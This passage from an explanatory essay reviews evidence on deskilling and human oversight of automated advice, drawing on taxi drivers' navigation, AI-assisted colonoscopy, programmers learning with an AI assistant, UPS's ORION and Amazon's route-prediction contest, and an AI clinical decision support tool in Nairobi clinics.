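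Navigational expertise has drawbacks. Woollett and Maguire (2009), in *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, found that taxi drivers knew far more than other people about London's landmarks and how they relate to each other, but had less grey matter at the front of the hippocampus and were worse at forming and keeping some new associations. Woollett and Maguire (2010), in *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, found that taxi drivers learned an unfamiliar town better than people who did not drive taxis, but did worse when they had to learn a new district and fit it into the London they already knew. A driver with an excellent memory of the old streets may therefore be slow to absorb a new road layout, and a satnav with a current map would help in that situation.

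The effects of the training also seem to fade. In *Talent in the taxi* (2009), Woollett, Spiers and Maguire compared a small number of retired taxi drivers with working ones. The retired drivers had less grey matter at the back of the hippocampus and did better on some of the memory tests that working drivers find difficult. They did not test whether working drivers who let a satnav plan every trip would change in the same way.

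### Doctors with the AI switched off

Medicine has better evidence on whether experts lose skills, because hospitals record what doctors find. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen. The clinics turned it on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. Each doctor had done over 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

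In the three months before the doctors began using the AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations on days without the AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may also have been busier in the second period. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), said that busier or more tired doctors might have missed more. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. The later patients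 were slightly younger, which should reduce the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which should increase it. A clear fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, although the adjustment only divided patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over.

Lost skill also does not easily explain the results from days when the AI was on. The doctors then found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, still fewer than before they had any AI. In 20 randomised trials, similar systems raised the figure by an average of 8 percentage points. Perhaps the doctors' own searching had become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, but a change in the patients or the workload would be a simpler explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials overstated the AI's benefit, because the doctors in them may also have done worse than usual when working without it.

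Much of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In their reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other critics, the researchers described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials.

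*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures count examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across, so comparing the changes within each row makes more sense than comparing the rows with each other.

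| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, they performed about as well afterwards as at the start, so they had neither lost skill nor learned from the AI. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were between 24 percent lower and 12 percent higher than before they had it. The adjusted Polish estimate was 31 percent lower, so the experienced Norwegians probably did not have a lasting loss that large.

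Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and the lost skill may return with time. But the experienced Norwegians got no measurable benefit from the AI, and doctors who take little notice of a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it.

Evidence from Japan also counts against the idea that doctors do worse without AI for as long as they have it on other days. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms and followed detection rates for three years. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, although three years of extra practice could have hidden a small loss.

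Van de Sande and colleagues argue that even a real fall in skill need not be a bad sign. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. A doctor who leaves the spotting to the AI might take more care to bring every fold of the bowel into view. Suppose a system raises the detection rate by 8 points when it is on, but the rate falls by 6 points when it is off. A clinic's overall detection rate then rises if the system is on for more than 6/14, or 43 percent, of examinations. In a hospital where the system is nearly always on, the loss would barely affect overall results. It would matter when the system missed a growth and the doctor had to spot it without help.

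### Programmers who learn with an assistant

All the doctors in these studies had learned to do colonoscopies before they used the AI. Beginners who have help from the first day may never acquire the skill. AI Navi, the app for taxi drivers in Yokohama, helped the less skilled drivers most, and they also had the most left to learn.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, supported and published the study. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

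The engineers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

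| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Let the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
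| Kept asking the AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, as good as the engineers without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged about 33 percent. These people chose their own way of working, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. To find out whether asking about concepts helps, researchers would have to assign people to do it.

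The study shows that people learned less in one session, but not that they lost knowledge they already had. Because the quiz came straight after the task, it also can't show how much either group would remember a month later. Saving the effort may be reasonable for an engineer who will use Trio once, but probably not for one who will have to check an AI's Trio code for the next five years.

### Directions that help people learn

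Satnav directions could draw attention to the surroundings. Dahmani and Bohbot suggest including landmarks, and Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss (2017) tested a version of this in *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems Lead to Incidental Spatial Learning*. People drove through a simulated city with either ordinary directions or directions that also told them something about a landmark at the turn. The second group later remembered the landmarks better, though nobody had asked them to learn the route.

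In *Rethinking GPS navigation*, Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021) replaced directions with a sound that users heard through headphones as if it came from their destination. Users had to choose their own way towards it, and they built up a more accurate mental map of the area than people who followed turn-by-turn directions. This is close to a tool that informs without recommending, since it tells people where the destination is but not how to get there. It suits walkers better than drivers, because a street that leads towards the sound may be one-way.

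Both designs help people learn a place as they pass through it, but neither experiment tested whether people who followed such directions for years would keep their general ability to navigate.

### Scheduled practice without the tool

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods when doctors work with the AI off, and to record performance with and without it separately. Nobody in the exchange of letters offered a test of this remedy, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that periods without AI are enough by themselves. The doctors there did nearly half of their later examinations (648 of 1,382) without AI. If the AI caused the fall in detection, working without it every other day did not prevent the fall. Practice may also need to include feedback on what the doctor missed.

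Airlines already have rules about practice. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in a plane or an approved simulator. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. Since 2019 airlines have also had to include manually flown departures and arrivals in simulator training.

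The evidence that practice preserves these skills comes mostly from comparing pilots who get different amounts of it. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach to a runway by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted a pilot's accuracy better than time since initial flight training did. Pilots do not choose between long and short flights at random, but both groups included captains and first officers, so rank alone can't explain the gap.

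Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that most could still control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles. Without the map display, some lost track of where the plane was or which navigational step came next, and some failed to recognise that an instrument had stopped working. Requiring a certain number of take-offs and landings does little to maintain those skills. Pilots expected to question a recommended route would also need regular practice at working one out without the computer.

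## How UPS and Amazon fitted route planning to their drivers

In the 1970s, UPS drivers in the United States planned their own routes every working day. A driver looked at the first few packages in the loaded van, worked out an order, delivered them and then did the same with the next few. UPS later built software called ORION to put the whole day's stops in order. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company developed ORION and brought it to 55,000 American drivers. All five authors worked for UPS, so the account, including its figures for costs and savings, is the company's own.

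### Why drivers could not use the first routes

Staff decide which packages go in which van, and ORION then chooses the order of the 140 to 160 stops on a typical round. ORION has to work quickly, because nobody knows exactly what is in a van until staff finish loading it, and the driver leaves immediately afterwards. UPS estimates that one wasted minute per driver per day would cost it $15 million a year.

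The engineers began with a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every place on a list. They added the delivery times that UPS had promised to customers, and tested the routes by following them in a car. After several months they concluded that drivers could not use these routes. UPS halted the tests and decided to close the project unless the engineers could show within 12 months that it worked.

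The routes clashed with how UPS already worked. Its engineers had long given each area a "base route", a fixed path along the streets that served businesses early and avoided congestion. Loaders filled the vans in roughly that order, and drivers roughly followed it. The new routes changed from day to day and didn't match the loading order, so drivers would have had to hunt for packages at each stop. Some routes combined a business's delivery with its package collection late in the day, which was cheaper than two visits, but the customers expected their deliveries earlier. The maps also had some customers in the wrong place.

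UPS had delivered packages for about a century but had few written rules for what made a route good. *At UPS, the Algorithm Is the Driver* (Rosenbush and Stevens, 2015) reports that the company's chief scientist asked Bob Santilli, a senior project manager, to describe a perfect route. Santilli spent several weeks on a single route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and the engineers drew rules from it, in effect writing down tacit knowledge.

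### Giving consistency a price

The engineers then changed what ORION minimises. It looks for the order of stops with the lowest total of

travel cost + waiting cost + lateness penalty + penalty for moving customers from their usual place on the route.

Each customer's usual range of positions on the route comes from past deliveries. Suppose a bakery has been anywhere from the third stop to the tenth, and each place outside that range costs 50 cents. Making the bakery the fourteenth stop adds a $2 penalty, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than $2 elsewhere. Planners can adjust the ranges, for example to keep routes closer to the base route at Christmas, when the vans are very full. The engineers also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because both can cause accidents.

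In October 2007 UPS's vice president of industrial engineering stopped a demonstration ride halfway through and asked whether the company had spent years telling its drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it. Drivers had always adjusted the base route to suit the day's packages, and Holland and colleagues say ORION's adjustments are better on average. In one of their examples, a driver went to two neighbourhoods twice each, and ORION's route, which went to each once, was 30 miles shorter.

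They also admit that "Some drivers can do better than ORION", partly because its data are incomplete and partly because it misses things a person would easily notice. They don't say how many drivers do better, or how often.

### Correcting the maps and training the drivers

In 2008 UPS tried ORION on every route at a depot in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers. Because the test covered the whole depot, UPS could not mistake a gain on one route at another's expense for an overall improvement. The overall result improved only after extra staff had corrected the company's data and maps and trained the drivers and managers. UPS repeated the test at two more depots in 2009 and later at another eight.

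No map on the market was precise enough, so UPS bought one and edited it, partly using records of what its drivers already did. Their handheld computers recorded the location of each delivery, and GPS devices in the vans recorded the roads drivers took and where they parked.

Preparing a route for ORION initially took 17 working days, mostly because of map corrections. UPS reduced this to six. At that rate, 700 people working full time would need just under two years to prepare 55,000 routes, instead of more than five.

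According to Rosenbush and Stevens, on the first of the six days trainers studied satellite images and asked the driver about small details of the route. On the third, they drove the route themselves in a rental car. They spent the fourth and fifth days riding with the driver to find out what ORION was getting wrong, and made a final trip together on the sixth. A depot then had to show a set improvement for at least two weeks before the team could move on.

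### The company's costs and savings

Holland and colleagues put the cost of building and deploying ORION at more than $295 million. INFORMS, the professional society that gave UPS an award for the project, put it at $250 million in *‘ORION’ delivers success for UPS* (2016). UPS estimated that ORION had saved $320 million by the end of 2015 and would save $300 million to $400 million a year once all 55,000 drivers used it. A finance team outside the project but within UPS checked the estimates.

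The expected reduction of 100 million miles a year comes to about 7 miles per driver per working day, which matches the 6 to 8 miles UPS reported from routes already using ORION. The company expected to save 10 million gallons of fuel, but even at $4 a gallon that is only $40 million. Most of the financial savings therefore have to come from elsewhere, mainly drivers' paid time. One driver told INFORMS that he used to make 110 stops a day and now made 115 to 118 in the same hours. UPS could count the extra stops as a saving, while a driver might see them as more work for the same pay.

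### When advice became instruction

Officially, ORION remained an advisory tool. According to Rosenbush and Stevens, a driver's handheld computer showed two sequences of stops for the day, one from ORION and one from the older system. Drivers could choose either, but had to explain why if they did not use ORION's. A UPS spokeswoman said that drivers were supposed to use their own judgement. Jack Levis, who led the project, said in Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* that people and technology did better together than either did alone.

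UPS also measured how closely drivers followed the route. Levis told Chiappinelli, in an interview in *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation*, that the company judged drivers on things they could control rather than on money saved. One question was "Are you overriding the system?" This makes some sense, since a driver can't control the traffic. BSR's *Looking Under the Hood* (2016), a case study by an organisation that works with companies on sustainability, adds that a few weeks were too short to measure a route's performance reliably. UPS therefore used the share of time that drivers followed ORION as an early sign of success. It had also learned that results could drop sharply after the training team left, because managers went back to comparing drivers with their own past performance.

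This measure doesn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Suppose two drivers each depart from ORION's order at 15 of 100 stops, and one saves two minutes each time while the other loses two. They finish the day an hour apart, but both have followed the route 85 percent of the time.

UPS's target was 85 percent compliance with ORION, according to *Meet ORION* (2014) by Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a reform group within the union that represents UPS drivers. TDU said that managers called drivers into the office and harassed them if they fell below 85 percent or drove more miles than ORION predicted. The union's contract did not recognise these targets, but it did let UPS fire drivers for "dishonesty" on the basis of electronic records alone. TDU opposes UPS management, and UPS's own accounts confirm that the company measured compliance, but they do not confirm the target or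 the harassment. TDU (2009) also reported that managers were already questioning drivers about departures from the recommended order in 2009, when only 68 drivers were using ORION.

For a driver who faces such a meeting, the recommended route is close to an order. TDU told members that if ORION's instructions made no sense, they should put the problem back on management, work as directed and write down who had directed them. *Don't Be a Runner*, from the union branch Teamsters Local 804, similarly says that following the company's methods is the best protection. This advice is sensible for drivers worried about their jobs, but following it loses much of the benefit of their experience. TDU reported that some early routes sent drivers the wrong way down one-way streets or back and forth across divided roads, mistakes that a driver can easily spot.

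In *Make UPS Deliver Less Harassment*, TDU called for the contract to ban discipline based only on data from ORION or other tracking systems. The union's official leadership was more cautious. When UPS later tested new tracking tools, the union's package division said it was investigating how they fitted the contract, according to FreightWaves' *UPS testing of telematics tools draws ire of union dissident group*.

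Drivers disagreed about ORION's routes. Tim Ahn, who had driven full time for 20 years, told Rosenbush and Stevens that ORION had him do things in the morning that saved miles later and that he wouldn't have thought of. Another driver said that a colleague with a rural route saved over 20 miles a day, but that his own urban routes had become longer and included more left turns. Some of the routes that annoyed drivers may still have been efficient, because drivers could see an extra trip but not the time it saved. For example, ORION might send a van past three houses and back again later because stopping in the morning would cause a longer delay elsewhere.

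Drivers also had little information for judging a route. In 2016 their handheld computers showed only the order of stops, although they could look at a map at the depot before they left. Supervisors who rode along sometimes had a map on a tablet. TDU's *Protect Yourself With the OJS Checklist* warned that the map helped them see where departing from ORION made sense. The route stayed fixed after the van left, so it could not adjust to a closed road or a driver's detour.

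UPS later removed some of these limits. FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25* reports that UPS gave drivers turn-by-turn directions and planned a version of ORION that would recalculate routes during the day. UPS's 2026 statement, *Proof Over Promises*, describes AI "embedded across planning, routing and execution" in a network that will adapt to changing conditions. It does not name ORION or explain how UPS now treats drivers who leave the route, so the compliance measures described here may have changed since the rollout.

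### Amazon's competition to predict its drivers

Amazon's drivers often left the routes its software computed because they knew where to park, when traffic was bad and which stops went well together. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a competition to build some of this knowledge into route planning. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2022) describe the contest and their winning entry in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*.

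Amazon released 6,112 routes from 17 depots, with an average of 148 stops per route. For each route, entrants could see the travel times between stops, the delivery zones, any promised delivery times and the order in which the driver made the stops. Each route also had a quality rating of high, medium or low. Cook and colleagues say that Amazon assigned the ratings for undisclosed reasons, but Shao and Cheng say that drivers assigned them (*Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics*, 2023).

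The entrants' programs then had four hours to predict the order of the drivers' stops on 3,072 routes that the organisers had kept hidden. A shorter route earned credit only if it was also closer to the route the driver had taken.

The score multiplies two numbers, and zero is a perfect match. The first measures whether stops that are next to each other in the prediction were also close together in the driver's order. Suppose the driver visited A, B, C, D and E, and the program predicts A, C, B, D and E. The predicted stops have positions 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 in the driver's order. With the depot as 0, the steps between positions are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1. Each step of 2 is one too long, so the total excess is 2. Dividing by *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is 10 for five stops, gives 0.2. The second number is roughly the average travel time per correction needed to turn one order into the other, so confusing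 two neighbours raises the score less than confusing two customers on opposite sides of town.

This formula penalizes errors in the time of day surprisingly little. If a program predicted a 148-stop round backwards, almost every pair of neighbouring stops would still be together, and the first number would be only 2/148, or about 0.014. The score would still be low after multiplying by the second number, even though the morning's customers would get their packages in the afternoon. UPS's penalty for moving customers from their usual place in the order would be very high for such a route.

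### Writing habits as rules

Cook and colleagues started with the fastest route and added rules that made it more like the drivers' routes. Their program repeatedly makes small changes to a route, keeping a change only if the new route is shorter and breaks the rules no more than the old one. They tested the rules on 1,107 released routes with high ratings and no failed deliveries.

| Route | Score |
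|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Fastest route | 0.070 |
| Also finishes each zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
| Also follows the order of zones in a similar past route | 0.033 |
| Also sweeps back and forth through groups of zones | 0.020 |

One rule is to finish each zone before moving to the next, as drivers usually did. A typical route had about 20 zones with seven stops in each. To order the zones, the program finds a past route from the same depot with many of the same zones, favoring highly rated routes. The last rule is based on the zones' labels. A driver might go through zones 1, 2 and 3 of group D and then return through zones 3, 2 and 1 of group C, like someone mowing a lawn.

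The version that Cook and colleagues entered used a few simple rules to predict the drivers' routes. It scored 0.0248 on the hidden routes, well ahead of the runner-up's 0.0353, and won $100,000. The organisers had allowed 12 hours for learning from the released data, enough to train a neural network, but this entry took only 109 seconds.

However, some of those rules may describe Amazon's software more than its drivers. Amazon did not publish the routes the software originally proposed. If the software already swept back and forth through the zones, a driver who followed its plan would show the same pattern. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the software's influence from the drivers'. Programs in the competition learned to imitate finished routes and not overrides, because nobody can identify an override without knowing what the software recommended.

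Researchers still use these data. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) describes a method that learns both readable rules about zones and drivers' apparent preferences for going from one zone to another. The method predicts routes better than models that learn only the preferences. Managers and drivers can also read the rules and object to them.

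### What the extra minutes buy

Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024) compare three routes for one set of Amazon deliveries in *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences*. The quickest route their software could find takes 172 minutes of driving. Amazon's route takes 177 minutes, and they describe it in one place as planned by Amazon and in another as the route the driver took. A compromise that resembles Amazon's route more closely than the quickest one does takes 174.5 minutes. Their program produces a range of compromises, so a manager can choose how much extra driving to accept for a more familiar route.

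UPS puts the cost of each extra minute per driver per day at $15 million a year, so five extra minutes would cost a fleet of its size $75 million. But this calculation covers only time on the road. On an average Amazon round of 148 stops, a driver would recover the five minutes by saving two seconds per stop, perhaps because parking was easier or the next package was at the front of the van.

The routes in this example also differ less than usual, because all three finish each zone before starting the next. The 172-minute route therefore already includes one of the drivers' habits. On the 1,107 routes that Cook and colleagues tested, the drivers' routes averaged 204 minutes, compared with 187 for the quickest routes that kept zones together and 181 for the quickest routes overall. To make up the 17-minute difference between 204 and 187, a driver would have to save about seven seconds at every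 stop. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it from these data. The competition would have rewarded a program for copying the drivers' slower routes whether or not the drivers had a good reason for the extra 17 minutes.

### Copied habits and transferred knowledge

UPS trained its drivers to follow a planned route, though it also took rules from Santilli's route and from past deliveries. Amazon's competition trained route planners to imitate drivers. A company that rewards drivers for following the plan may lose the corrections that made experienced drivers valuable, and a planner that imitates drivers may copy their mistakes.

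The Amazon data contain a small example of such copying. By the estimated times in those data, drivers missed the promised delivery window at 647 of 163,177 stops. When Cook and colleagues constrained their best program to meet the windows, its score got worse, from 0.0199 to 0.0215. An entrant who wanted to win was therefore better off ignoring the windows, which shows that matching drivers and serving customers are different aims. The missed windows don't prove that the drivers were careless, since few stops had a tight window and the estimates may have been wrong.

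The same problem arises with any habit. If drivers leave the planned route at noon because they like a particular café, software that learns only from their movements could make the detour part of everyone's route. The high ratings might filter out some bad habits, but that depends on what they measured. A safer method is to ask drivers why they left the route and then check whether the change helped. According to a case description on a Harvard website, UPS collected drivers' explanations and used them to refine ORION only if the result was a faster or better route.

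Learning from drivers also moves their knowledge to the company. Levis told Chiappinelli that UPS's leaders had wanted to "take information out of people's heads" and put it into databases. UPS had already done this with its van loaders, who each memorised up to three base routes until the company began printing labels that showed the van and shelf for every package. Holland and colleagues say that good loaders had become hard to find and keep, and that the labels made the job easier to learn.

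A planner that includes where to park would help a new driver, or a substitute when the regular driver is ill. It would also make experienced drivers easier to replace. This need not lower their wages, since UPS says its drivers are still among the best paid in the industry. But drivers were not in a strong position to refuse to share the details of their routes. Trainers asked for these details on the first day, and UPS later measured drivers on how closely they followed the resulting plan.

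It is hard for a company to make drivers follow its recommended routes and also learn from them. Roads, customers and parking change, so the company needs drivers to keep leaving the recommended route when they know better. If they stay on it to avoid a meeting with their manager, the records will mostly show the software's earlier advice.

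## What makes a human's final say real in clinics and in law

UPS drivers were officially free to leave ORION's route, but a driver who expected to be called into a meeting for doing so was less free in practice. The same can happen in a hospital. Suppose nurses in an emergency department enter each patient's age, symptoms and blood pressure into software, which gives the patient a triage score from 1 to 5 that sets how soon a doctor will see them. The nurses may change any score, but they leave 98 percent of them alone. It isn't obvious from that figure whether the nurses or the software decide who goes first.

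A nurse has a real final say if the patient's place in the queue would change whenever she had good reason to think the software's score was wrong. For that, she needs time to look at the patient before the score takes effect. She needs information that didn't come from the software, such as how the patient looks, because otherwise she can only reread the same numbers. She needs the authority to change the score herself, and she must be able to disagree without being reprimanded or having to spend ten minutes on forms. She also has to find out later what happened to her patients, or she can't learn when to trust her own judgement.

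Any of these can be missing while the others are in place. A nurse with plenty of time and full authority can't catch a wrong score if all she sees is the number. Another may see that a patient is grey and sweating, but leave the score unchanged because a colleague got into trouble for changing one.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and a supervised year. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinical officers' work. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

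Penda's first version, in 2024, gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored good advice. The 2025 version runs in the background. When a clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software checks everything entered so far. It then shows one of three signals:

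- A green tick means that it found no concerns.
- A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up means a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. They can then change the plan or leave it as it is.

Vyonne Njeri, one of the clinical officers, described a yellow alert in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri could examine the baby herself, so she didn't have to rely on the alert alone.

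Penda first tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda also had to limit red alerts, because clinicians start to ignore them when there are too many.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The final groups had 57 clinicians with it and 49 without. The paper's stated total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

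| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March onwards (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The published figures imply that, from March onwards, diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. Even with the tool, the graders found a significant fault in the treatment in about half of visits.

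The graders saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. When two doctors graded the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, and about 39 percent answered. Of these, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

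### The coaching behind the results

During the first month, Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. The software ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could calculate their rate too. The rate began at 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so clinicians who were supposed to see the alerts left problems unresolved about as often as those who couldn't see them.

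Part of the trouble was that the software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good, and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Clinicians who used the tool well coached their colleagues each week, and Penda showed each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20 percent in the AI group and stayed at 40 percent in the other group.

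Ranking people on how often they resolve the software's alerts is uncomfortably close to UPS's measure of compliance. Penda had at least checked the alerts first, and it describes the rankings as encouragement. But a clinician who wants a better rank has a reason to clear the alerts even when they are wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. If that clinician rightly kept the prescription, the visit would count against them.

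The colours are a poor substitute for checking the care. The graders found no significant treatment error in 32 percent of visits that ended with the treatment alert still red, and found one in 34 percent of visits that ended with it green.

The clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the software's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent in the AI group and did not fall in the other group.

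Clinicians find it harder to learn from their patients. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9 percent compared with 12.3 percent). Korom and colleagues think this reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. A clinician who assumed that patients who didn't go elsewhere had been treated well could wrongly conclude that the inappropriate medicines were the better choice.

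### The later trial

Most of the researchers on a second trial came from outside Penda. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned the officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a patient returning with the same symptoms or a clinician having missed a diagnosis.

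Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Michigan Public reported this as a 23 percent decrease in failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI Consult. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 24 saw one without it.

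The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a drop in failures from 2 to 1 percent. Bilal Mateen, one of them, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool. Of the 1,000 red alerts they also reviewed, they considered 918 mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and only 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so clinicians were free to disagree with it. Since the advice was usually good, the main problem was probably that they relied on it too little.

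*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying pattern from an audit of the earlier, button-operated version, in which doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024. Clinicians adopted at least part of the software's harmful advice in 67 of 115 cases (58 percent). But when their own first notes contained a risk to the patient, they used the software's advice to reduce it in only 22 percent of cases.

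Clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice over good may be misleading. When the researchers reviewed the cases marked as most serious, they found that most involved omissions, such as the software endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. In such a case, the clinician agreed with the software without having followed it.

Jonathan Chen of Stanford University, who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public it was important because it went beyond simulated tests. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, was more cautious. Before the trial came out, he noted in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, March 2026) that two studies of the tool had shown different results, and warned against celebrating too early. He later told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm, "so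 oversight has to stay active".

### What 98 percent agreement can hide

Suppose two triage nurses each see 1,000 patients and change 20 of the software's scores, so their final scores match the software's 98 percent of the time. The first nurse assesses every patient herself, disagrees with 20 scores and changes them all. The second disagrees with 100 scores but changes only 20, because she is rushed and her manager questions every change. The first nurse has the final say whenever she disagrees with the software, while the second has it only one time in five. A third nurse could reach the same 98 percent without assessing any patients, by changing every fiftieth score.

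Like UPS's compliance figure, the rate doesn't show whether the changes help. Suppose the software gives the correct score to 950 of the 1,000 patients. If all 20 of a nurse's changes fix errors, 970 patients end up with the correct score. If she picks the 20 at random, she will fix about one error and spoil about 19 correct scores, leaving about 932.

A lower rate would be no more informative. A nurse who changes 200 scores may be careful, or may just dislike the software. The hospital can learn who is deciding only if it records what happens when a nurse and the software disagree, not just the final score.

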